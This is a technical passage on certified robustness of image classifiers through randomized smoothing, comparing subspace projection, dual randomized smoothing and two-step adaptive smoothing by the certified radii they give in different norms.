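If the subspace contains overall brightness, as any natural one for photographs does, the projection preserves an equal increase in every colour value, and R_∞ is exactly r/√d, the same as without the projection. The best case, r/√k, occurs when the projection keeps k of the colour values and discards the others. For an ImageNet image with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, keeping 3,072 values would raise the radius from 0.76/255 to 5.4/255, if the network could still reach that p_A from one value in 49.

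Projection helps more in l1. If every colour value contributes equally to a subspace with a tenth of the dimensions, the l1 radius is √10 ≈ 3.2 times r, while the l2 radius stays at r. The standard guarantee still applies because the projection is fixed in advance. The drawback is that the network may lose accuracy on projected images.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* down-samples the image into two smaller ones, with m and n values, and smooths each separately. It proves an l2 guarantee for the original image and an upper limit on the certified radius that scales as 1/√m + 1/√n. For equal halves this is 2.8/√d, where d is the number of values in the original image, so the limit improves by a constant factor but still shrinks at the same rate as d grows.

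Adaptive smoothing uses several noisy looks at the image, where earlier looks decide what later ones show. In a two-step version, the system first sees the whole image with noise σ₁ and uses it to choose a mask that keeps at most k colour values. It then sees the masked image with fresh noise σ₂. A composition theorem from differential privacy covers the fact that the mask depends on the first look, and gives

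$$R_\infty = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A)}{\sqrt{d/\sigma_1^2 + k/\sigma_2^2}}.$$

With σ₁ = 1 and a mask that keeps a quarter of the values, σ₂ can be as low as 0.29 for the same l-infinity radius as a single look at σ = 0.5. The network sees the relevant values with less noise, so p_A may rise. An attacker can influence the mask only through the noisy first look, unlike when the noise is chosen by inspecting the clean image. The theorem accounts for this influence, so the guarantee is as strong as the standard one.

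The gain comes with smaller radii in other norms. A perturbation concentrated inside the mask appears in both looks, so at the same p_A the l1 and l2 radii are 45% smaller than with a single look at σ = 0.5. Yang and colleagues' dimension limit still applies, because the two looks together form one noise distribution per input and the certificate uses only p_A.
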